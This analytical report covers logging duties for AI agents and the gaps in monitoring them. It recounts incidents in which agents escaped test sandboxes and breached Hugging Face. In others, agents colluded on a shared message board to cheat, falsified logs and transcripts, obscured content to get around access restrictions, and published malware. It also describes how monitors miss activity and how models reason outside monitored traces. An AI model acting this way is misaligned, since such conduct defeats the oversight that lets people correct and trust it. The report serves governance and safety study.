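Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's intended purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep these logs as part of the documentation those rules already require.

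Article 12 is based on the purpose of the log rather than the purpose of the agent's actions. It covers an event if a record of it would help someone notice a danger or monitor the system, whereas purpose-scoped coverage includes an action if it served a task such as hiring an engineer. Suppose a recruitment agent tries to open the payroll database for no reason connected with hiring. A narrow reading of purpose-scoped coverage could leave the attempt out, but Article 12 would very likely cover it as a sign of risk. Conversely, a provider might argue that Article 12 does not require a separate entry for every public web page the agent read about a candidate, even though reading each one served the hiring task.

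Article 12 does not list channels, so a provider could not leave relevant events out of its logs just because they happened in a shell. The retention duties are narrower and cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the recruitment agent sent candidates' names to a subagent on another company's service, the deployer would have to keep its own system's log of the request but not the other company's log of what followed. A US broker-dealer's duty has no such limit, and JPMorgan was fined for failing to keep employees' WhatsApp messages.

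The high-risk category also fits general-purpose agents awkwardly. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation, but a company can use the same agent for supplier contracts and job applications. Article 25 partly addresses this. A company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including ensuring that the system can log what Article 12 requires. The company may not realise it has done this if an employee asks the office assistant to rank some CVs.

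These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### Records across several agents

When several agents share a job, the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), makes whoever runs the orchestration layer responsible for joining their records into a coherent whole. The orchestration layer is the software that starts agents and passes work between them. The document came out of an international AI safety meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents includes auditability among its ten principles.

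In the contract renewal example, the purchasing company would be responsible because its own agent started the subagent that obtained the credit report. The company would have to connect the subagent's records to the rest of the job, so in practice it would need a contract that gave it access to those records. Responsibility becomes less clear if the credit service's agent then calls another agent, because the credit service is now doing part of the orchestration.

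The consensus has no legal force, and its main report describes itself as "not a policy document". Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that some practices, especially for systems with several agents, are still being researched.

### What triggers each duty

| Text | Trigger | What to record | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 17a-4(b)(4) | Content: a communication relates to the firm's "business as such" | Messages and internal memoranda; prompts and outputs are in dispute | Binding |
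| FINRA's 2026 and 2027 reports | Technology: a member firm uses generative AI or agents | Prompts, outputs and agents' activity | Suggested practice, alongside binding rules |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | System type, usually set by the risk of its intended use | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Singapore Consensus | Role: running the orchestration layer | Coherent records across agents | Voluntary |

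None of these texts starts from a list of channels, but none covers everything an agent does for a given purpose. Suppose the purchasing agent belonged to a US broker and was renewing a market data subscription. The broker would probably have to keep the signed contract, since Rule 17a-4 separately covers written agreements related to the firm's business. The web chat in which the agent accepted a three-year term is a communication with an outsider, but whether the broker must keep it depends on whether buying data is part of its "business as such", which *Arete* does not settle. The script that collected competitors' prices sent no business message that the rule would clearly cover.

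The AI Act would not fill the gap even if the broker also operated in Europe, because buying market data is not a high-risk use. FINRA's suggested activity logs could cover the whole renewal, but only if the broker chose to keep them and extended them to the shell and the browser.

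## What agent activity does channel-based monitoring miss?

A monitor records an agent's work only in the channels someone has connected it to, usually the tools they expect the agent to use. Most of these gaps are side effects of ordinary work, such as an engineer trying a new tool. In 2026, two of the largest AI companies disclosed such gaps in their own monitoring.

### How monitors are attached

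Deployers usually attach a monitor through an adapter in the agent framework, at a tool gateway, or to the session transcript. The transcript is the harness's record of its exchange with the model, including instructions, replies, tool calls and results.

Wang and colleagues note that adapters need continuous upkeep because frameworks keep changing their interfaces and event formats. Proxies, programs that relay and copy every call to the model, need upkeep for the same reason, and either method can change how the agent runs. Wang and colleagues' engine supports nine frameworks, so a company whose staff adopt a tenth would need another adapter.

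A transcript usually records the most agent activity, because it contains everything the model received and produced. In the renewal example, it would have included the text of the script that collected competitors' prices, which the gateway missed. It would not have included the pages the script fetched, unless the script passed them back to the model.

AI companies rely heavily on transcripts to monitor the agents they use internally. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the usual procedure. Separate AI models, called monitors, read the transcripts and flag suspicious activity, and people then judge whether it is a real concern.

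### What OpenAI's 99.9 per cent counts

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. These agents can reach some company systems and read the code behind OpenAI's safeguards, and in some cases they could try to change it. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives all messages, reasoning traces, tool calls and tool outputs from each session. It reviews the session within 30 minutes of its end, and if the session looks suspicious, assigns it a category and severity level and passes it to people.

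Over five months the monitor examined tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's run). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as a model coherently scheming against its developer. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from bespoke or local setups, which the company was working to connect.

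The 99.9 per cent is the share of traffic that the monitor reviewed. The rest may have left a transcript somewhere else or none at all. "Traffic" could mean sessions, model calls or volume of text. If it means trajectories, and there were 20 million of them, the monitor never examined 20,000. A session also counts as covered when its transcript reaches the monitor, even if the agent started a program whose later activity the transcript doesn't show.

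OpenAI needed a total to calculate any percentage. Getting one was probably easier for OpenAI than it would be for most deployers, because it runs the models its agents call. The company can count those calls even when an engineer's local setup sends no transcript to the monitor. A business that rents models from several suppliers would have to piece together a total from invoices and usage reports.

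The total also included only internal coding. In July 2026, agents running OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring of reasoning traces had focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads", which include tests and training runs. The March figure could therefore be accurate without covering the kind of work that led to the intrusion.

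OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluations of its most advanced models, and aims to cover "all workloads where the model is connected to tools". That is a much better total to measure coverage against, because it depends on what the agent can do instead of which part of the company is using it. OpenAI estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

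OpenAI also compared the monitor's alerts with employee reports. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported, as well as others they had not. A reader of the online announcement objected that employee reports were a low bar because they could not show how the monitor would perform against behaviour designed to evade it. The reader argued that a lack of serious alerts might only mean that nobody had tested the monitor hard enough.

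The author replied that a model would first have to devise such an attack, and that the monitor should notice the planning because current models' reasoning seemed easy to monitor and hard for the models to control. The author also called testing the monitor against deliberate evasion a high priority.

The reply is somewhat persuasive for sessions that the monitor receives, provided the model writes its plans down, but it doesn't address sessions that never reach the monitor. The comparison with employees is limited in the same way, because staff mostly notice what happens in their own sessions, and the monitor was already reading nearly all of those. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor misses in real traffic.

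### Tools that nobody connected

The simplest gap is a tool or local setup that never sends anything to the monitor. An engineer may run an agent from a homemade script because the standard software lacks a feature, or a team may adopt a framework before anyone has written an adapter for it. An update can also rename an event, and the adapter then stops recognising it. Most of OpenAI's missing 0.1 per cent was of this sort.

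Unmonitored activity may be a small share of the total, but it can include consequential actions. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report that Anthropic published in August 2026, describes an agent outside the company's offline monitoring that deleted a large number of tasks. Someone had started it with an option that skips the usual permission checks. The execution logs were missing, so Anthropic could not establish what the agent had been trying to do. A setup outside the standard tools can easily lack both logs and a person approving each step.

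A company can also wrongly believe that it has connected a monitor. According to the same post, from May 2025 to April 2026 a filter for dangerous biological requests never ran on the conversations in which contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. There were about 133 million of these conversations, involving about 50,000 people. A setting intended for internal tests had switched off the filter's blocking and, by accident, its logging.

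These were mostly open-ended conversations between people and models, with no agent involved, but the same fault could affect an agent's log. There were no alerts for eleven months, but a working filter would also have produced none if nobody had asked anything dangerous. Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could search them later. Staff read 62 that an automated search had flagged and found none that gave an attacker usable help.

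### Services outside the deployer's systems

Agents often work through services that the deployer does not run, such as search engines, booking sites and hosted programming tools. The deployer may have a record of what the agent sent and received, but the service has the record of what happened in between.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives an example in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI had misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an external service on the open internet to try to reach the infrastructure that ran the test. This triggered a security alert in AISI's systems. The attempt caused no damage and leaked nothing, but AISI acknowledges that it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

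AISI received an alert because the model's target was AISI. If the code had contacted another organisation, AISI would have had the transcript of what the model sent to the service, but probably no alert and no direct record of what the code did there.

Anthropic's three security-test incidents also involved outside systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found the incidents in six of them. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left it available. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

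The main failure here was in review, because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. The earliest incident dated from April, but when the company started looking in July, it found all three incidents by the next day. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases found in a later, much wider search came from tests built by the same partner. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

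But even a complete transcript doesn't fully record what happens outside the deployer's systems. In one of the three incidents, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The transcript could show the model publishing the package and any data that came back, but only the owners of those 15 systems could give a full account of what the package did on them.

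In the Hugging Face breach, the victim had a detailed record of the agents' actions for several days before their deployer, OpenAI, knew that its agents were involved. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports, and disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement only on July 20, after an alert about activity inside its own systems led it to stolen Hugging Face credentials.

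*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes further cases that AISI and OpenAI disclosed on a single day in August. In one case an agent used false identities to try to plant malware, and in another an agent broke into a real website.

### Work divided between agents

A monitor can also record the work of two agents but nothing that shows they were doing the same job. Wang and colleagues' monitor stores links between events that can connect a subagent's work to its parent's, but only if compatible monitoring software follows the task from start to finish.

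The link breaks easily in ordinary work. A script may start a background process that keeps running after the agent's session ends, or an agent may queue a job for another agent. In the renewal example, the credit agency's subagent might have logged its search thoroughly, but under the agency's own reference number. Each company could then have a complete record of its own part of the job, but neither would be able to connect the two records.

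Agents can also work together when none of them started the others. In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal package store that OpenAI had provided for installing software. In one of the first notes, an agent asked whether any other agent could upload a missing file.

Greenblatt (2026) summarises an investigation of the incident by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Someone reading a single agent's transcript might have seen it exchange a few notes. Only reading many transcripts together would have shown the size of the operation. Many workloads also shared one login for the store, which would have made it harder to trace actions there to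 a particular agent. Separate logins, like those BNY gives its "digital employees", would have helped.

Several people at OpenAI saw parts of the activity. An internal team noticed an agent using the message board in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to connect suspicious activity to the test and the improvised message board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that incident-response leaders still did not understand the significance of the agents' communication in early July. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that staff failed to notice the collusion for weeks.

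*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* gives a milder example. Several Claude agents shared a notebook while producing data for a safety experiment. One agent had misgivings about the task, decided only to refine existing methods instead of looking for new ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Later agents did the same. Researchers were mainly following automated scores, which looked normal, and it took three days before someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook. Anthropic had a record of the decision and its effect on the other agents, but the scores did not use it.

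### Records that the monitor cannot read

Some activity leaves a record that the monitor cannot interpret. For example, an agent may compress a folder before sending it, or a browser agent's log may consist of screenshots when the monitor reads only text. Software may also truncate long outputs to save space or remove personal details to protect privacy. In Nian and colleagues' terms, such actions are covered but may not be recoverable.

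A readable log entry can also lack context. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that a browser log may show that an agent pressed a button marked "submit" without showing that this started a formal process or changed who could see a record. To learn what the click did, a monitor would need information from the application behind the web page.

Outside users of a model may also be unable to read its full reasoning trace. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of part of its analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Where it had access, the models often cheated without any reasoning about the cheating in the trace.

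Agents sometimes make their own records harder to read. IT Brief UK describes a case from OpenAI's internal monitoring in which an agent encountered an "Access is denied" error and tried to obscure suspicious content while working around it. The monitor caught this attempt, but if other agents disguised their actions more successfully, their sessions would still count towards the 99.9 per cent, because the monitor received them.

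### How common are the gaps?

Little public information exists about how often these gaps occur. *When Agents Act Unwatched* comes closest to a general survey, covering 46 research papers and 17 other documents. Of these 63 sources, 40 clearly described the tools through which the agent acted, and 15 did so partially. Thirty-seven clearly described monitoring or a trace of the agent's actions, and 23 did so partially. Only six clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, and only two clearly described a way to recover from a harmful one.

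These figures reflect only public information, and undocumented systems may be better or worse. The survey's sources were chosen because they had enough detail to study, so a typical agent's documentation is probably less detailed. One person did most of the classification, and the survey reports no independent check of it.

The survey also did not measure whether the traces were complete. A source could count as clear if it described a history of the agent's tool calls, even if the agent could do other things that left no trace. The 37 clear cases therefore show that logging is a familiar part of agent design, but they don't measure either kind of coverage.

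### Accident and avoidance

The people who ran the systems created many of the gaps by accident. A contractor pipeline was misconfigured, and a test environment had an internet connection it was not supposed to have. Across its three incidents, Anthropic found no model that deliberately tried to escape its test environment, although one model continued its attack after recognising that its target was real.

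Other gaps arise because an agent works around an obstacle. The agent that met the "Access is denied" error was trying to finish its task, and it eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged the behaviour, and changing those instructions made similar cases less frequent but did not eliminate them. As of March, the company had seen no evidence that its agents had motives beyond their assigned tasks.

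Difficult tasks seem to make such workarounds more likely. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of ExploitGym (198 of 898), but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI's model also went to an outside service during a test that it could not solve. If this pattern holds more widely, agents will tend to leave the expected channels when the tools there are not enough. A deployer that checked its coverage only on routine jobs would then overestimate it.

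The evidence that agents deliberately interfere with records is more limited. Greenblatt reports that some agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs so that the automated scorer would accept their cheating. OpenAI confirms that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, and were explicit about the deception in their reasoning. However, none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use changed the logs that its graders and monitors received, and it saw little evidence that the models were trying to deceive human reviewers. The agents were clearly willing to falsify a record to get a better score, but it is much less certain that they would do so to escape human oversight.

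How much a small gap matters depends on its cause. If an adapter fails at random, the missing 0.1 per cent of activity will probably resemble the rest. If agents leave the recorded channels because a restriction blocked them, the missing activity will contain more of the actions a reviewer would want to see.

As with the broker-dealers' missing messages, a deployer could count an unrecorded purchase as a gap without knowing whether the agent was avoiding the log or had used a new tool. The cause matters more for fixing the gap. A new adapter may be enough for a tool that nobody had connected, but it will not help against an agent that can switch the adapter off or edit its log.

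## Should the duty to record reach an agent's reasoning?

An agent's reasoning trace may be the quickest way to find out why it left the recorded channels. It is harder to decide whether a purpose-based rule should require the deployer to keep that trace, because the financial rules offer no direct precedent. Rule 17a-4(b)(4) covers messages and internal memoranda but not a broker's thoughts. It needed no exemption for thoughts because they leave nothing to keep, whereas an agent's reasoning often leaves a record.

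### Between a memorandum and a thought

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It chooses each token through a calculation whose intermediate results are lists of numbers called activations, then adds the token to its input and calculates again. A reasoning trace therefore works like the figures someone jots down during long division. The figures aren't written for anyone else to read, but the later steps depend on them. Much of the model's calculation stays in the activations and never becomes text.

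What happens to the text afterwards depends largely on the harness. It may feed a trace into the next model call, send part of it to another agent, or delete it. The contract renewal could produce reasoning of several kinds:

| Where the reasoning ends up | In the contract renewal | Nearest equivalent at a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to another agent | The brief asking a subagent for a credit report | Internal memorandum |
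| Carried into a later step | A note that the supplier offers a discount for three years | Note in a client's file |
| Written, then discarded | A comparison of one-year and three-year terms, which the harness deletes | Rough working on scrap paper |
| Passed on in a form people cannot read | A memory stored as numbers, which next year's agent loads | Memorandum in a private code |
| Never written | A preference for the longer term that exists only in the activations | Thought |

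The brief to the subagent is an easy case. A memorandum in code would be easy too, because the SEC's test depends on content. The discarded comparison is harder. Although it is written, which matters a lot under American rules that cover texts but not phone calls, it communicates nothing to anyone.

### Why keep traces?

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that monitors that read a model's reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only its actions. Longer reasoning traces were typically easier to monitor, and the leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

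*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI, May 2026) reaches a similar view, based on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities. It describes the trace as currently the most informative signal for monitoring. Watching actions alone gives a minimum level of oversight, which is enough only where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Accepting a three-year term is not incriminating, and the record of it would look the same whether the agent had compared the costs or had taken the first offer that would finish the task.

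*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) adds the legal argument that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. The court in *Arete* had other evidence of what the representatives knew, but the reasoning trace may be the only evidence of what an agent knew.

Another reason to keep text sent to a subagent is that the subagent acts on it, whether or not it reveals the first agent's real reasons. If the first agent wrote that the supplier had agreed to a credit check when it had not, that false statement would have affected what the subagent did. An investigator would need the text to understand the subagent's actions, just as an examiner needs a manager's instruction to understand a trader's.

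### What a trace can leave out

A private trace is less dependable, because it can describe the work accurately and still omit the reason for it. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A reviewer who trusts a reassuring trace may also look less closely at the action that followed it.

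Agents can also tamper with their records. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the message board. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were all small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. The risk of tampering is mainly a reason to copy the reasoning, as the model produces it, into a store the agent cannot reach, though the copy would still include any misleading text the model wrote.

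A model may write differently if it expects someone to read its reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on AISI's December findings, adds that agents in OpenAI's own tests wrote markedly less reasoning once told that a monitor was watching. In AISI's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace, or chain of thought, that the evaluator was reading it. Text written for a reader is closer to a communication than to a thought, which strengthens the comparison with a memorandum and makes the text weaker evidence of how the model reached its decision.

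Recording a trace does not by itself alter the model. The risk arises when a developer penalises the model in training for what the trace shows. A model penalised for mentioning a forbidden shortcut can learn to stop mentioning it while still taking it.

Some of this damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, worked with three models whose traces had become less useful, each for a different reason: compression, training against a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. They rewarded each model for writing traces with high mutual information with its own output, meaning that reading the trace would greatly reduce uncertainty about the output. The method needs no monitor and no labelled examples of bad behaviour, and traces became easier to monitor in all three cases. But researchers had degraded these models on purpose, and most deployers do not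 train the models they use. A deployer can keep traces and decline to pass them back for training, but how informative they are to begin with depends on the developer.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

These arguments are about written reasoning, but the newest models can do more without writing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

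One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any working. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among tested models was about six minutes. In another test, researchers told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to do it consistently in reasoning traces of tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often they omit things unprompted.

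The minutes are estimates of difficulty for a person, and mathematics is very different from purchasing. Still, most decisions in an office job take much less than six minutes' thought. A buyer might choose between a one-year and a three-year contract in seconds, so older models could probably have made that choice without writing a reason. The increase to 40 minutes matters more for elaborate plans, such as a deception with several stages, which a model would once have had to work out in writing.

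OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looks for the causes. Its researchers studied two stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model reasons without a written trace, and how well it can control what the trace contains. They varied four parts of model development:

- Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, improved unwritten reasoning. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which falls as predictions improve.
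- Some changes to the model's architecture also improved unwritten reasoning.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, could increase its control over the trace.
- Training on text that other models had generated could do the same.

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, and a model that could hide its reasoning might not. OpenAI still expects traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

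The finding on control is less settled than the one on pretraining. An earlier OpenAI study found that models were surprisingly poor at controlling their reasoning traces, and that control fell quickly with more post-training, the stage that usually includes reinforcement learning. The effect may depend on how a developer does that training. Other evidence supports the link with pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the blogger draganover (2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity consistently goes with more unwritten reasoning, and wants all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

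Developers lower perplexity to make models better, so unwritten reasoning will probably grow whatever the recording rules are. This weakens the objection that a duty to record traces would cause more reasoning to go unwritten. It also means that a duty limited to written reasoning would cover a smaller share of an agent's reasoning each year.

### Translating activations into text

Reasoning that a model never writes exists only in its activations. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, now gives priority to reading activations because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though the team does not consider them reliable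 enough to be a primary line of defence.

Anthropic published one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, in May 2026 (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation, *h*, and writes a description of it, *z*. The second uses only that description to produce an approximation of the activation, *ĥ*. Training reduces the average squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*, on the reasoning that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of the activation's information.

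The researchers score the rebuilt activations by the fraction of variance explained. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is a perfect match. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions lose 20 to 40 percent of the variance.

The training goal doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable, so the researchers tested the descriptions separately. In one experiment, a model was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, which suggests that the description contained information the model was using.

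The tool can also reveal things the trace omits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised a test on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, against less than 1 per cent of real conversations. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16 per cent, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic also had an automated auditor look for a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor found it in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the tool and in under 3 per cent without it.

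Those gains are useful to an investigator, but the tool's descriptions fall well short of a record. They sometimes invent details. Researchers can catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but they have no independent account of what a model believed. The tool also uses a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, describing one activation for every token of a 1,000-token trace would take 300,000 tokens. The descriptions are closer to an expert witness's opinion about a document than to the document itself. A deployer that had to record unwritten reasoning could not use this tool to show that its record was complete or correct.

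### A middle position

The duty to record could depend on whether an agent passed its reasoning on. During covered work, the deployer would have to keep, in readable form, any reasoning the agent sent to another agent or a person, saved in a file, or carried into a later step. For unwritten reasoning, the duty would cover only the resulting actions. This rule extends the treatment of memoranda by analogy and is not an existing standard.

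"Passed on" needs a boundary, since a model uses every word of its trace to write the next one. The end of a model call is a practical boundary. The duty would then cover text that survives into a later call, but not text that the harness deletes when the call ends.

Two incidents from 2026 suggest that the line would cover a lot of useful material. It would have covered the notes that OpenAI's agents left in the package store and the notebook that several Claude agents shared. Both shared texts contained important evidence that an investigator could have used without each agent's private trace.

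The readable-form condition would be easy to meet at present. Taylor and colleagues observe that today's systems store memories and communicate with other systems in text, but that future ones may keep memories as lists of numbers. A deployer would then have to translate what its agents exchanged, with the problems that translation brings, or stop them from exchanging it. Experts disagree about how soon this will matter. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the May report, lists several of their disputes, including whether models that reason entirely in their internal states will replace those that reason in text.

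The position is weaker in its treatment of unwritten reasoning. In another of AISI's December tests, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, according to 凤凰网科技, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

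The monitor in that test had access to the actions but failed to recognise what they amounted to. A deployer could likewise achieve full purpose-scoped coverage by recording every action and still miss a harmful plan. The experts AISI interviewed also disagree about whether monitoring actions, combined with safeguards such as blocking or reversing suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm.

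The middle position also leaves out discarded traces, although traces are currently the most informative evidence available. If two companies ran the same agent on the same job, the one whose harness deleted traces after each call would have to keep less, so a company could reduce its duty by changing a setting. An obvious fix is to require the deployer to keep any trace it receives from the call that produced a covered action, for a shorter period if storage is a concern.

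Even then, traces should not count towards the coverage figure. Suppose a model writes reasons for eight of the ten actions in the contract renewal, and the company keeps all eight. Its coverage of written reasoning is 100 per cent. If a newer model writes reasons for only three actions and the company keeps those, coverage is still 100 per cent. Channel-defined coverage has the same fault, because the total it measures against shrinks along with the record. A more useful figure is the share of covered actions that have a readable reason attached. This would fall from 80 to 30 per cent, and the company would see that it had less evidence of why its agent acted.

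Many deployers could not keep full reasoning traces, because a company that rents a model may receive only part of its reasoning, or none, while the supplier holds the rest. A rule could make such a company responsible for the brief its agent sent to the credit service, but it would have to separately require the supplier to preserve the reasoning behind that brief.

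## Would it be simpler to record everything or confine agents to recorded channels?

A purpose-based rule requires someone to decide what each action was for. A deployer could avoid that decision by recording everything its agents do, or by confining them to channels it already records.

### The case for recording everything

If a company records every action, nobody has to decide whether the credit report was for the contract renewal or for a general review of suppliers. A complete log also includes actions that a narrow purpose-based rule could miss, such as the recruitment agent's attempt to open the payroll database.

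People also often learn only later which records matter. When Anthropic searched its old test transcripts in July 2026, it found an intrusion from April that nobody had noticed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) presents a benchmark for identifying which agent in a group caused a failure, and it treats the inputs and outputs of each step as essential evidence. The step that caused the failure may have looked routine at the time.

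A company can record everything only on the channels it has connected. If the agent's browser bypasses the gateway, the supplier's web chat will be missing even from a log meant to be complete. Recording everything means the company doesn't have to judge what each communication is for, but it still has to find the channels.

### Storage and review

Text takes little storage if the company avoids saving it repeatedly. Suppose a run takes 1,000 steps and each step adds 2 kilobytes of text. The finished transcript is 2 megabytes. A monitor that saved the complete input before every model call, including text it had already saved, would store about 1 gigabyte, because the 1,000 inputs would average 1 megabyte each. At 10,000 runs a day, the finished transcripts would take 20 gigabytes and the complete inputs would take 10 terabytes. Screenshots from browser agents would add much more.

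The work of review is harder to reduce, because false alarms increase with the number of harmless actions a monitor examines. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an automated check on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The check wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

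The table applies those rates to a hypothetical company where one action in 10,000 is harmful and a person spends five minutes on each alert. In the last row, the company doubles its logging by adding a million mostly routine actions, ten of them harmful.

| Actions reviewed per day | Harmful actions | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Hours of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.8 on average | 40 | 3.4 |
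| 1,000,000 | 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 340 |
| 2,000,000 | 110 | 91 | 8,000 | 674 |

Doubling the logging produces 4,000 more false alarms a day and catches about eight more harmful actions. The real rates would differ because 52 cases is a small sample and because Anthropic built the check to block actions before they run, where a false alarm usually means the agent has to retry once.

People also get worse at reviewing as the volume rises. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6 per cent blocked it, and the share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the testers were not working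 on their own projects, but the decline within sessions suggests that staff asked to read everything would also miss more as they went on.

A company could still record everything, routinely review only the riskiest tenth, and search the rest when something goes wrong. But the review figures are a reason not to assume that a larger log means closer oversight.

### Personal data

Records that contain personal data can create legal obligations even if nobody reads them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes. The data must also be "limited to what is necessary" for those purposes, a requirement called data minimisation. The GDPR also limits how long organisations may keep data that identifies people.

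These rules do not forbid broad logs, and security can be a good reason to keep one. But "we might need it later" is a weak reason for a company to keep a particular person's data. In the renewal example, the agent also tidied a colleague's calendar. A log of everything would store those calendar changes, which might reveal a medical appointment, alongside the purchasing records. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents working across different contexts can carry information from one where it is appropriate into another where it is not. A single log of all their work makes it easier for anyone who reads it to do the same.

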